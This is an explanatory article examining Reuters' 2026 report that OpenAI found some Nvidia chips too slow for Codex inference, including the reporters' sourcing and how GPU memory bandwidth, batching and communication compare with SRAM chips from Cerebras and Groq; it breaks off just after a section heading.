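# OpenAI's dissatisfaction with the speed of Nvidia chips for coding and other inference work

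## What did Reuters report, and on whose word?

In February 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was unhappy with how slowly Nvidia's chips answered some requests, especially those to write software. The two companies depended heavily on each other. OpenAI ran most of its models on Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia was in talks to invest in OpenAI.

Training builds a language model, and inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. The model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a chunk of text that is often only part of a word. Fortune (2025) described inference as the point where AI stops being a sunk cost and becomes a service that earns revenue, which puts companies under pressure to cut both cost and latency, the time a user waits for the first token or the whole answer.

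Output speed is the number of tokens per second that one user receives, while throughput is the total number per second that a system produces for all its users. A system can have excellent throughput and still make each user wait a long time. This difference explains much of the apparent contradiction between OpenAI's public statements and the anonymous complaints.

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that performs many calculations in parallel. GPUs were first used for computer graphics and now dominate AI; AMD sells a rival line. Cerebras and Groq are much smaller companies that design chips to produce answers quickly. Cerebras, of Sunnyvale, California, makes what VentureBeat called wafer-scale processors, single chips that each take up nearly a whole silicon wafer. Groq is a startup whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025. Both firms rely on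 SRAM, fast and costly memory built into the same chip as the processor, while a GPU fetches most of its data from separate memory beside the chip.

### What the sources told Reuters

Reuters published *OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives*, by Max A. Cherney, Krystal Hu and Deepa Seetharaman, on Monday 2 February 2026. The people who described OpenAI's dissatisfaction were all anonymous. The reporters gave the number of sources for most of their claims, and that number falls quickly as the claims become more specific.

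| Claim | Sources Reuters cited |
|---|---|
| OpenAI was unsatisfied with some of Nvidia's latest AI chips and had sought alternatives since 2025 | Eight |
| The complaint was slow answers on particular tasks, such as software development and AI communicating with other software | Seven |
| OpenAI had discussed chips for faster inference with startups including Cerebras and Groq | Two |
| Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq ended OpenAI's talks with that company | One |
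| The problem was especially visible in Codex, OpenAI's product for writing code | One |
| OpenAI staff put some of Codex's weakness down to Nvidia's GPU-based hardware | One |
| OpenAI's changing product plans altered the kind of computing it needed and bogged down its talks with Nvidia | One |
| The new hardware would eventually supply about 10% of OpenAI's inference computing | One |

Eight sources is a lot for a story about private dealings between two companies. The seven who spoke about speed were presumably most of the same eight, though Reuters did not say so. The complaint covered only some of Nvidia's chips and some of OpenAI's work. "AI communicating with other software" presumably means that a model sends a command to another program, reads the result and continues. Nothing in the story suggests that OpenAI found GPUs too slow for training, where Reuters called Nvidia dominant.

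The claims about Codex are much less well sourced. One source said the trouble showed up most in Codex, and one source said that OpenAI's staff blamed the hardware for "some of Codex's weakness." Reuters' wording leaves open whether this was the same person. The second claim is also a report of what other people believed, and repeating it without the word "some" would overstate it. OpenAI's engineers were well placed to judge, but a coding assistant can be slow for reasons unrelated to the chip, such as the model writing a very long answer or running slow programs along the way.

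The Reuters story gives no measurements, such as tokens per second or waiting time, and no target that Nvidia's hardware missed. It also does not name the generation of chip at issue. The story therefore leaves unclear whether OpenAI wanted answers a fifth faster or ten times faster. Better software on the same GPUs might well achieve the smaller gain, but the larger one would be hard to achieve that way.

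The reporters also did not say where their sources worked, which matters because several parties had something to gain. A person close to a chip startup would have reason to describe GPUs as slow, and someone involved in the investment talks might have wanted to improve one side's bargaining position. There is no evidence that any source acted on such a motive. Seven or eight people agreed, which makes it less likely that one interested party planted the story, but this does not apply to the claims that came from a single source.

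The reporters gave the technical explanation in their own voice. They wrote that inference requires relatively more fetching of data from memory than training does, that GPUs' external memory adds delay, and that OpenAI had therefore focused on companies whose chips have large amounts of SRAM. They added that two competing products, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, relied more heavily on chips Google designed for this kind of calculation. That would give OpenAI a plausible commercial motive to seek other chips, but the reporters gave no speeds for any of the three companies' products, so we can't tell from the comparison whether OpenAI's were slower.

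Part of the story had support beyond the anonymous accounts. Cerebras and OpenAI had announced a commercial deal in January 2026, which shows that OpenAI had looked beyond Nvidia. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also told reporters on a call on 30 January, three days before the story ran, that customers using its coding models would "put a big premium on speed for coding work." He named the Cerebras deal as one way to meet that demand, and said that speed mattered less to casual ChatGPT users.

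OpenAI's chief executive had already confirmed on the record that the company wanted faster hardware for coding and had bought some. The claim that OpenAI went elsewhere because it found Nvidia's chips too slow for this work rests on anonymous sources. It is a small inference from what the chief executive confirmed, since a company content with the speed of its existing chips would have had little reason to pay a new supplier for faster ones.

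### What the companies said in public

In a statement to Reuters, Nvidia said that customers kept choosing it for inference because it delivered "the best performance and total cost of ownership at scale." Total cost of ownership is the purchase price of a machine plus the expense of running it over its life, including electricity and upkeep. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company relied on Nvidia for the vast majority of its inference fleet and that Nvidia delivered the best performance per dollar for inference. Neither statement addressed how quickly an individual Codex user received an answer.

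Altman replied again after publication, in a post on X. Gallagher (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman Says Nvidia Makes the Best AI Chips in the World*, a brief item for Bloomberg on the evening of 2 February, quoted Altman praising Nvidia's chips as the best in the world and hoping that OpenAI would remain "a gigantic customer for a very long time." He added, "I don't get where all this insanity is coming from." Gallagher cited the Reuters story as context, but Altman did not name it or dispute any particular claim in it. By "insanity" he could as easily have been referring to several days of speculation about a rift between the two companies.

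Reuters stood by its account. Its updated story, which Aaj TV published on 3 February as *OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2026), added Altman's post and still cited the eight sources.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, used the word "nonsense" about reports of tension with OpenAI in Taipei on Saturday 31 January, two days before Reuters published anything about chip speed. The Reuters story quoted the remark a few lines above Nvidia's statement, so a hurried reader could mistake it for a reply to the story. (Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, as Constantin (2026) noted in *'Hard to imagine the AI industry without Jensen'*.)

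Huang was answering a Wall Street Journal article from the day before. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Halts Plan to Invest $100 Billion in OpenAI, WSJ Says* (2026), the Journal had reported that Nvidia's planned investment had stalled after people inside Nvidia raised doubts about it. Reporters asked Huang whether he disliked OpenAI's approach to business and worried about the competition it faced from Alphabet and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Huang called it nonsense to say that he was unhappy with OpenAI, and Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Huang denies he is unhappy with OpenAI* (2026) recorded the same denial along with a promise of a "huge" investment. His denial concerned Nvidia's alleged unhappiness with OpenAI, so it has no bearing on whether OpenAI was unhappy with Nvidia's products, which was the subject of the 2 February story.

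### The Wall Street Journal's account of Codex

The Wall Street Journal later supported the least-supported part of the Reuters story, its account of Codex. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on computing hardware, quotes a Journal passage in which OpenAI engineers found that Nvidia's chips were not powering Codex quickly enough, "frustrating users with long wait times." According to the passage, this happened before OpenAI signed with Cerebras, so no later than January 2026. The Journal wrote that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was already looking elsewhere for chips by then.

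The passage probably comes from a long Journal article on Nvidia's financial power by Berber Jin and colleagues. A blog post by Low (2026), *Nvidia Is Using $5 Trillion Valuation To Further Dominate the AI Boom*, reproduced the article's opening on 27 March 2026, so the Journal published it within two months of the Reuters story.

The Journal's account is useful support for Reuters' report, though weaker than an independent measurement would be. Reuters had one source for the trouble in Codex and one for the staff's diagnosis. The Journal described engineers facing the problem and users complaining about the wait, and it stated both as fact in its own voice. The timing also fits what Reuters' eight sources had said about a search that began in 2025. But the passage names no engineer, cites no source and gives no more figures than Reuters did. The Journal's reporters may have spoken to some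 of the same people. They were also writing after Reuters had made the complaint public, and people tend to remember a problem the way it has already been described in print.

Lockwood also goes further than the quoted passage, in which the Journal reports long waits and slow chips. Lockwood adds in the notes that Codex's latency was too high because Nvidia's GPUs focus on throughput, and that Groq's success followed directly from that. The link to throughput is a reasonable inference, but it is Lockwood's own and should not count as the Journal's finding.

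An earlier Journal article, from 27 February, supports the broader claim that OpenAI was looking for alternatives. Wccftech quotes it as reporting that OpenAI had spent the previous few months shopping for "more efficient alternatives to Nvidia's chips." But Reuters' sources had complained about speed, while efficiency usually means getting more work out of each dollar or unit of electricity, which is close to what OpenAI's spokesperson had said Nvidia did best.

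### Speed per user and performance per dollar

Taken quickly, the anonymous claims and the public statements look incompatible. Either Nvidia's chips disappointed OpenAI or they were the best available. A little arithmetic shows why both can hold. Three relations are enough:

- throughput = number of users served at once × output speed per user
- cost per token = cost of the machine per second ÷ throughput
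- time to receive an answer ≈ wait for the first token + number of tokens in the answer ÷ output speed

Suppose, with invented figures, that two machines each cost $36 an hour to run, or one cent per second. The first serves 200 users at once at 50 tokens per second each, for a total throughput of 10,000 tokens per second, so a million tokens cost $1. The second serves only 10 users at once but gives each of them 500 tokens per second. Its total throughput is 5,000 tokens per second, so a million tokens cost $2.

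If a user of each machine asks for a 2,000-token answer, the first machine takes 40 seconds to generate it and the second takes 4, not counting the wait for the first token. The first machine delivers twice the performance per dollar, but the second is ten times as fast for each user. A company that owned only machines of the first kind could truthfully call them the best value on the market and still hear its programmers complain about the wait.

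People who sell these chips describe the same trade-off. In *Groq CEO谈“芯片架构”*, a Chinese account of an interview with Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, 张 reports that Ross advised anyone who wants only the lowest cost per token to use GPUs, have each one process a very large number of requests together, and accept somewhat slower responses. Ross compared GPUs to eighteen-wheel lorries and Groq's chips to the vans that make the final delivery. He had Groq's chips to sell, so his concession about GPUs and cost is more believable than his praise for Groq's speed.

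Buyers also treat speed as a separate product. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, cited the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for about two and a half times the speed, which later fell to less than double. SemiAnalysis's own engineers eagerly took the offer, though a customer who cared only about performance per dollar would have had no reason to take it.

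OpenAI's statement to Reuters doesn't contradict the seven sources, who were talking about the speed of answers on particular tasks. "Performance per dollar" is a measure of cost, and a supplier can lead on it without giving any single user the fastest answer. If Nvidia powers "the vast majority" of the fleet, a minority could still run on other hardware. The sources' complaint also doesn't imply that OpenAI would have saved money by leaving Nvidia.

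Other statements are harder to reconcile. Nvidia claimed "the best performance" as well as the best total cost. If performance there meant output speed for each user, the claim would contradict what the seven sources said. The qualifier "at scale" suggests that Nvidia meant large fleets serving many people, where throughput is the natural measure, but Nvidia did not define the term. Altman's praise of Nvidia's chips as the best in the world is too general to test. If the Journal's "more efficient" meant cheaper per token, then OpenAI's statement about performance per dollar and the Journal's account of OpenAI's search for other chips cannot both be right as they stand. The later passage about Codex again called Cerebras's chips "faster and more efficient", but only "in some instances", which reduces the conflict.

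OpenAI's choices for Codex in the following months fit the reading that it valued Nvidia's chips but wanted something faster for part of the work. It kept its main coding models on GPUs. NVIDIA wrote that OpenAI trained and served GPT-5.3-Codex, released in the same month as the Reuters story, entirely on GB200 NVL72 systems. OpenAI's *How NVIDIA engineers and researchers build with Codex* (2026), a customer story from 12 May, described a later version of Codex as running on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 hardware. Both pages are promotional, and neither company would have used them to discuss slow answers, but which hardware a product runs on is easy to state correctly. When OpenAI put a coding model on Cerebras chips in February, it said GPUs would remain at the core of both its training and its inference, according to InfoQ (2026).

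## Why can a GPU be slower for one user than a chip built around SRAM?

Reuters attributed the slowness to the time a GPU spends fetching data from its external memory. This is broadly right, but one user's wait also depends on how many other users share each fetch and how long the chips spend passing results to one another. A hypothetical model with round numbers shows how these factors combine.

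### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers set during training. For each token, the chip works through the weights layer by layer, doing about two arithmetic operations per weight. If a model uses 100 billion weights per token and stores each in one byte, the chip has to read 100 gigabytes of data and do about 200 billion operations for each token.

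Inference begins with prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt at once. The chip fetches each weight once and applies it to every token of the prompt. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300 systems that run Codex, performs up to 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and fetches 8 terabytes per second from its memory, according to Nvidia. For a 10,000-token prompt, the arithmetic would take 0.4 seconds and fetching the weights only 0.0125 seconds, so faster memory would hardly shorten this stage. Engineers call such work compute-bound, and GPUs are very good at it.

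Decode is the stage in which the model writes its answer. Each token depends on the one before, so the chip must finish one before starting the next. For each token, it fetches all 100 gigabytes of weights and uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition. On the same GPU, the arithmetic for a token takes 0.04 milliseconds and the fetching takes 12.5 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, and they still draw power while idle, as *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) points out.

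A GPU's balance of arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth is poorly suited to decoding for one user. Blackwell Ultra can perform 625 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but decode for one user needs only about two operations per byte of weights, a figure that *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) also uses. According to *FengHuang* (2025), Qwen3 models need roughly 100 times as much data per operation in decode as in prefill. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, explain how the imbalance in GPUs arose. Makers scaled their inference chips down from training systems, and nobody had yet designed a GPU solely for language-model inference. Arithmetic also improved much faster than memory. Between 2012 and 2022, the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose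 17-fold.

### The ceiling for one user

Because decode spends nearly all its time fetching data, a simple division gives the fastest speed that one user can hope for:

- output speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

One Blackwell Ultra can generate at most 80 tokens per second for the invented model (8,000 gigabytes per second divided by 100 gigabytes). A 2,000-token answer therefore takes at least 25 seconds, however fast the GPU can multiply. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a smaller model, with 14 gigabytes of weights, on an older Nvidia A100. The A100's memory limits it to about 145 tokens per second for one user, although its arithmetic units could produce roughly 10,000.

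Besides the weights, the chip reads stored data about earlier tokens. In a step called attention, a model relates each new token to every earlier token of the prompt and answer. This uses two sets of numbers for each earlier token, the keys and values, which the system stores in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Each user has a separate cache that grows with every token, and in a standard model the chip rereads all of it to write the next one.

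These caches can be large. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, a study from Nvidia's research arm, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated that Meta's Llama 3 405B needs a 15.75-gigabyte cache for a single user with 64,000 tokens of context, or about a quarter of a megabyte per token of context. If the invented model had a cache of the same size, the GPU would read about 116 gigabytes for each token it generated, and the ceiling would fall from 80 tokens per second to 69.

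Real systems run below the ceiling set by memory bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia GPUs, with one user at a time. The slowest card reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth. The H100, with eleven times the bandwidth, reached only 27%, so a prediction from bandwidth alone overstated its advantage about threefold. Small models probably exaggerate the problem, because reading them from memory takes only a few milliseconds and any fixed software delay is a large share of the total time. For larger models, Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, a study for the research group Epoch, assumes that an H100 sustains 75% of its peak bandwidth. At that rate, the invented model would run at 60 tokens per second.

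### Eight GPUs are less than eight times as fast

Dividing the model among several GPUs shortens the fetching time. With eight GPUs, each holds an eighth of the weights and all eight fetch at the same time, so fetching takes about 1.6 milliseconds instead of 12.5. That would allow 640 tokens per second.

However, each GPU computes only part of a layer's result, so the GPUs have to exchange and add up their parts, in a step called an all-reduce, before the next step can begin. With only one user, the GPUs exchange little data, so most of the time goes to starting the exchange and passing messages between them. Erdil counts up to four exchanges per layer and estimates their timing with a formula from the code of Nvidia's communication library. The formula gives about 9 microseconds for an exchange among GPUs in one server.

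If the hypothetical model has 100 layers, 400 exchanges add 3.6 milliseconds to every token. Each token then takes about 5.2 milliseconds, most of it spent on communication, and the speed drops from 640 tokens per second to about 190.

How serious this is depends heavily on the assumed delay. Davies and colleagues assume only 0.2 microseconds per exchange within a small group of chips, and three exchanges per layer, which would let the same eight GPUs reach about 615 tokens per second. They were estimating what well-engineered hardware could achieve and took their delays from specialised fast links, whereas Erdil started from software that Nvidia's customers use. Erdil acknowledges that some providers may have written their own faster code for these exchanges. Slow GPU responses could therefore be partly due to software and links, which a supplier can improve without changing the memory.

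Adding more GPUs brings diminishing gains in speed. Davies and colleagues calculated how fast Llama 3 405B would run for a single user on chips similar to Nvidia's Blackwell. The result was 86 tokens per second on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128, so 16 times as many chips made it about nine times as fast. Erdil, assuming the older H100 and longer delays, calculated a limit of 122 tokens per second for a similar Llama model, reached with 48 GPUs. Beyond that, each extra GPU would add more time to the exchanges between GPUs than it saved in fetching data from memory.

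Erdil's simplest model gives a rule for this limit. When the operator has chosen the best number of GPUs, the time per token varies as

- (total communication delay)^(2/3) × (bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth)^(1/3)

Making the memory eight times as fast halves the time per token, while cutting communication delay to an eighth reduces that time to a quarter. Erdil concludes that communication delay is the tighter constraint for large systems, and Ma and Patterson likewise rank the delay of the links above their bandwidth in importance. Slow memory forces the operator to spread a model across many GPUs, which adds communication delay. The usual account, that GPUs are slow because their memory is slow, leaves out this added delay.

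### Many users can share one fetch

Using a whole GPU to serve one person at 80 tokens per second would be too expensive, so operators use batching, in which the chip fetches the weights once and uses them to generate the next token for many users at the same time. The extra arithmetic adds almost no time because the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

Suppose one GPU costs $3.60 an hour, or a tenth of a cent per second, and each user has about 4,000 tokens of context, which take up one gigabyte of cache. The first four rows of the table follow from the bandwidth formula. The last row has fewer users, each with a much longer context that takes up 16 gigabytes.

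| Users in the batch | Tokens of context per user | Data read per step | Output speed per user (tokens/s) | Throughput (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 101 GB | 79 | 79 | $12.63 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 120 GB | 67 | 1,333 | $0.75 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 200 GB | 40 | 4,000 | $0.25 |
| 160 | 4,000 | 260 GB | 31 | 4,923 | $0.20 |
| 10 | 64,000 | 260 GB | 31 | 308 | $3.25 |

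Going from one user to twenty reduces each user's speed by about a sixth and cuts the cost per token by 94%. Going from 100 to 160 reduces speed by almost a quarter and saves only five cents. Davies and colleagues found an even better trade-off where each user's speed is highest. For a smaller Llama model with short contexts, giving up about 10% of that speed produced nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

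Users in the same batch slow each other down because each has a separate cache. The chip fetches the weights once for the whole batch but has to read every user's cache individually, so attention stays limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. When a model runs on several GPUs, a larger batch also increases the amount of data they have to exchange. Erdil finds that this is why fast service often needs small batches.

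The GPU's calculation speed sets another limit. With negligible caches, Blackwell Ultra could serve about 312 users of the invented model before calculation took longer than fetching data from memory. In the table, its memory fills up first. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, 268 of its 288 gigabytes are usable, and the weights and caches for 160 users with short contexts take up 260.

A GPU with full memory is slow for every user. Reading 288 gigabytes at 8 terabytes per second takes 36 milliseconds, so a system that reads everything in memory for each step can give each user at most 28 tokens per second. To go faster, the operator has to put less in each GPU's memory, either by serving fewer people or by spreading them over more GPUs, which leaves the buyer paying for unused memory.

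Long contexts make this worse. In the last row of the table, ten users with 64,000 tokens of context each fill the same GPU that held 160 users with short contexts. Each user gets the same speed as before, but each token costs sixteen times as much.

Model designers have found ways to shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, stores a compressed version of the keys and values and does extra arithmetic to use it. This tradeoff works well on a GPU, which has arithmetic capacity to spare. Judging by totals from Davies and colleagues, a user with 128,000 tokens of context needs about 4 gigabytes of cache on DeepSeek-V3 and more than 30 on Llama 3 405B.

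### Models that use only part of their weights

Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts (256 in DeepSeek-V3), and the model picks a few of them for each token. A model can therefore hold a trillion weights but use only 100 billion for any one token.

For a single user, eight GPUs still have an ideal ceiling of 640 tokens per second, because they read 100 gigabytes per token. But the system has to hold all 1,000 gigabytes, since the next token may need different experts. It also has to fetch scattered blocks of weights, which *ThAME* (2026) describes as saturating the memory's bandwidth.

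Batching works differently with these models, because different users need different experts. Erdil estimates the share of expert weights that a batch reads as

- 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

where b is the number of users and s is the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses. For the trillion-weight model, s is about 10. One user reads 10% of the weights, ten users read 65% between them, and fifty read practically everything.

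On eight GPUs with ideal communication and short contexts, a lone user gets 640 tokens per second, ten users get 98 each, and fifty get 64 each. Going from one user to ten cuts each person's speed by 85% and raises total throughput by only about half. By contrast, the first twenty users of the ordinary model in the earlier table barely slowed one another. After about fifty users, the batch already reads all the weights, so further users share those reads and add little delay.

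The estimate is rough because it treats all the weights as belonging to experts, although some are used for every token, and assumes that users' tokens are assigned to experts independently. It still suggests that very fast service is especially expensive on GPUs for mixture-of-experts models, because speed requires small batches, in which users share few expert weights. Davies and colleagues reached a milder conclusion, that larger batches slow users of such models only slightly. However, their single-user speeds for DeepSeek-V3 appear to count nearly the whole model as read for every token, which would hide most of the slowdown from larger batches.

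### Drafting several tokens and checking them together

Speculative decoding can avoid running a large model once for every token. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, as it would process a short prompt. Fetching the large model's weights once can therefore yield several tokens.

The check compares the probabilities that the two models gave the drafted token. If the large model's probability is at least as high as the small model's, the system keeps the token. Otherwise, it keeps the token with probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. When it first rejects a token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for that token from a corrected distribution. The output then has the same probabilities as text from the large model alone, so its quality doesn't drop.

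If the large model accepts each token with probability α and the small model drafts γ tokens at a time, one round yields on average

- (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α) tokens

With 80% acceptance and four drafted tokens, each round produces an average of 2.95 tokens. On one GPU, a draft model with 8 billion one-byte weights would take 1 millisecond per token. A round would then last 16.5 milliseconds, with 4 for drafting and 12.5 for checking, and the speed would rise from 80 tokens per second to about 179. Erdil measured acceptance rates between 70% and 90% for pairs of Llama models. He calculated that, at the same cost per token, speculative decoding raised speed by about two thirds for a 70-billion-parameter model and doubled it for the 405-billion-parameter one.

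The gain is less certain for a mixture of experts, because four drafted tokens may need four different sets of experts. Checking them would mean reading 34% of the trillion-weight model instead of 10%, according to Erdil's formula for batches. That is 3.4 times the data for 2.95 tokens. The real result should be better, since neighbouring tokens probably share some experts. The problem disappears in a large batch because the system reads nearly all the experts anyway.

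Speculative decoding can therefore make GPUs perhaps twice as fast for one user without new hardware, but chips with faster memory can use it too.

### Keeping the weights inside the chip

A GPU's external memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is a set of stacked chips with a limited number of connections to the processor. SRAM consists of many small blocks, each next to the arithmetic units that use it. All the blocks can deliver data at the same time, so their bandwidths add up.

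Cerebras takes this furthest. Its wafer-scale chip, the WSE-3, has 900,000 small cores with 44 gigabytes of SRAM spread evenly among them and a bandwidth of 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) per second, according to Cerebras' *The Wafer-Scale Advantage*. In August, Cerebras (2026) announced a faster version for its CS-4 system, with a bandwidth of 43.2 petabytes per second and the same 44 gigabytes of SRAM. Groq's original chip, the language processing unit (LPU), is far smaller, with 230 megabytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of up to 80 terabytes per second (Groq, 2024).

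The table compares them with two generations of Nvidia GPU. Nvidia lists the memory bandwidth of the newer one, Rubin, as 19.2 terabytes per second, though another Nvidia page has a preliminary figure of 22. The last column counts only the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each, and leaves no room for caches.

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read all of its memory | Chips needed to hold 1,000 GB |
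|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB HBM | 8 TB/s | 36 ms | 4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB HBM | 19.2 TB/s | 15 ms | 4 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (in the CS-3) | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 ms | 23 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo (in the CS-4) | 44 GB SRAM | 43,200 TB/s | 0.001 ms | 23 |
| Groq's original LPU | 0.23 GB SRAM | up to 80 TB/s | 0.003 ms | 4,348 |

The two kinds of chip differ most in the fourth column. A GPU needs tens of milliseconds to read everything in its memory, while an SRAM chip needs a few microseconds. An operator can therefore fill an SRAM chip's memory without making users wait while the chip reads it.

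Dividing bandwidth by bytes, as for the GPU, greatly overestimates the speed of the invented model on a Cerebras wafer. The result is 210,000 tokens per second, but the model doesn't fit on one wafer, and the wafer's external connection carries only 150 gigabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis. Bringing in 100 gigabytes of weights from elsewhere would take two thirds of a second per token, about 50 times slower than one GPU.

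Cerebras therefore spreads the layers over several wafers and keeps each layer's weights on its wafer. Each wafer computes its layers and passes a small set of intermediate results to the next. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism. Cerebras split a 70-billion-parameter Llama model over four wafers this way.

For the trillion-weight model on 23 CS-3 wafers, the time per token has these parts:

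- reading 100 gigabytes of active weights takes about 5 microseconds in total
- 200 billion operations take about 13 microseconds, partly at the same time as the reading
- 23 handovers between wafers, at the 5 microseconds that Cerebras gives, take 115 microseconds

That comes to roughly 130 microseconds, or a little under 8,000 tokens per second. The arithmetic estimate uses 15.6 quadrillion operations per second. Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion, which assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight calculations, and SemiAnalysis derived the lower figure by removing that assumption.

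Actual speeds are lower still. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026), puts the CS-3 at about 2,000 tokens per second per user on the largest models. The remaining time probably goes to moving data between the cores of each wafer and reading caches. Even 2,000 tokens per second is about three times the ideal speed for eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and ten times the estimate that included the delays of Nvidia's standard software.

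The speed advantage is thus much smaller than the bandwidth advantage. A CS-4 wafer has more than 2,000 times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, yet Cerebras advertises its system as up to 30 times faster for each user than GPU systems. Once memory is this fast, communication limits the speed, as it does in a large group of GPUs. A wafer has an advantage there too, because much of the data that GPUs would exchange over external links moves within a single piece of silicon.

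Groq gets its speed by spreading a model over many small chips, called LPUs. Its compiler schedules in advance what every chip does in each cycle, so the chips run the model in a fixed sequence without having to coordinate memory access as they run. Even if only one LPU at a time worked on a user's token, reading 100 gigabytes of weights would take 1.25 milliseconds, enough for 800 tokens per second before accounting for communication between chips. Splitting each layer across several chips can shorten the read time further. Nvidia's newer Groq 3 LPX rack uses the same approach with larger chips and holds 128 gigabytes of SRAM.

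### The price of small memories

SRAM takes up a lot of space. SemiAnalysis estimates that it fills half the area of Cerebras's wafer, yet the wafer holds only slightly more data than one of the eight 36-gigabyte memory stacks beside a Blackwell Ultra. Newer manufacturing doesn't help much because SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras went from 18 gigabytes in its first generation to 40 in its second, but only to 44 in its third.

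Holding a trillion weights takes far more power with SRAM-based chips than with GPUs. Four Blackwell Ultra GPUs draw at most 5.6 kilowatts in total. Twenty-three CS-3s would draw about 530 kilowatts, based on the 23 kilowatts each that Xie and colleagues give, and 4,348 of Groq's original chips would average about 800 kilowatts. These systems aren't equivalent, since the CS-3s and Groq chips can generate far more tokens per second than four GPUs. But a buyer has to pay for all the CS-3s or Groq chips before the model can produce its first token.

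The 23 wafers hold 1,012 gigabytes, which leaves 12 for caches after the weights are stored. One user of Llama 3 405B with 64,000 tokens of context needs more than that. Each additional wafer has room for the caches of fewer than three such users and adds another handover to every token.

A pipeline also needs several users at once. While one wafer processes a user's token, the other 22 are idle unless they are processing other users' tokens. Keeping them all busy takes at least 23 concurrent requests, each with its own cache. SemiAnalysis finds this ironic because the wafer's strength is speed with small batches, yet the pipeline pushes operators towards larger ones.

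SemiAnalysis calculates that 24 CS-3 systems cost as much as five racks of Nvidia's GB300, each with about 20 terabytes of HBM. After each rack had loaded its own copy of the trillion weights, the five would have about 95 terabytes free in total, enough for nearly 6,000 of those 64,000-token caches, while the 24 wafers would have room for three. The wafers have about 175 times the total bandwidth of the racks but about a hundredth of their memory.

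Cache compression makes the comparison much less lopsided. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and a heavily compressed cache. Xie and colleagues found that about 20 Cerebras systems could run it with a million-token context, presumably storing each weight in about half a byte. About 40 systems could handle 256 requests at once, but would require more than $20 million and a megawatt of power. SemiAnalysis had already conceded in May that with compression and enough simultaneous users, Cerebras might look attractive even for models above a trillion parameters.

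The makers of SRAM chips have also added external memory. Cerebras (2024) offered the WSE-3 with at least 1.5 terabytes of external memory from the start, and each CS-3 now comes with a separate server that can store caches. But moving a 16-gigabyte cache over the wafer's 150-gigabyte-per-second connection takes a tenth of a second, long enough for the system to write 200 tokens. Ma and Patterson conclude that "SRAM-only solutions are insufficient", because language models outgrew the memory that Cerebras and Groq could put on their chips. Both work at Google, which designs chips that rely on HBM, but the capacities in Cerebras's and Groq's own documents support the conclusion.

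In practice, the limit restricts how much context a service offers. According to SemiAnalysis, Cerebras's public service accepted at most 128,000 tokens in May 2026, and almost half of the 432,000 requests SemiAnalysis had collected from coding tools were longer.

SRAM chips also provide less compute per dollar for prefill. A WSE-3 performs about three times as many operations per second as one Blackwell Ultra, but SemiAnalysis treats a wafer as comparable in cost to about 16 GPUs. Operators can avoid this problem by running prefill on GPUs and sending the finished cache to the SRAM system for decode, but they then have to guess the right proportion of each when ordering. Xie and colleagues point out that a company with only GPUs can move them between the two stages as its customers' habits change.

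Davies and colleagues compared the economics across a range of speeds. For a small model with short contexts, their hypothetical wafer-scale chip gave a user 1.6 times the speed of the system with external memory, and at that speed it produced at least ten times as many tokens per watt. When users accepted slower answers, the SRAM designs were nearly ten times less cost-effective than the others. With 128,000 tokens of context, they couldn't serve even the small model. The study comes from Nvidia, and its hypothetical wafer had only 11 gigabytes of memory, a quarter of what Cerebras provides, so it probably overstates how soon a real wafer runs out of memory. It appeared in July 2025, five months before Nvidia licensed Groq's technology.

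## Why does speed matter more for coding than for chat, and how much of the wait comes from the chip?

Chat users mostly need an answer to appear as fast as they can read it. Adults read about four English words a second, which is five or six tokens. A model that writes 50 tokens per second is about nine times as fast, so extra speed changes little once the answer starts to appear. Models that reason at length before answering are an exception, since the user has nothing to read until the reasoning ends. Programmers who give a job to a coding tool have to wait for everything the model writes before they get working code, including the large part that nobody will read. Altman drew the same distinction between coders and casual users in January.

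### One request becomes many model calls

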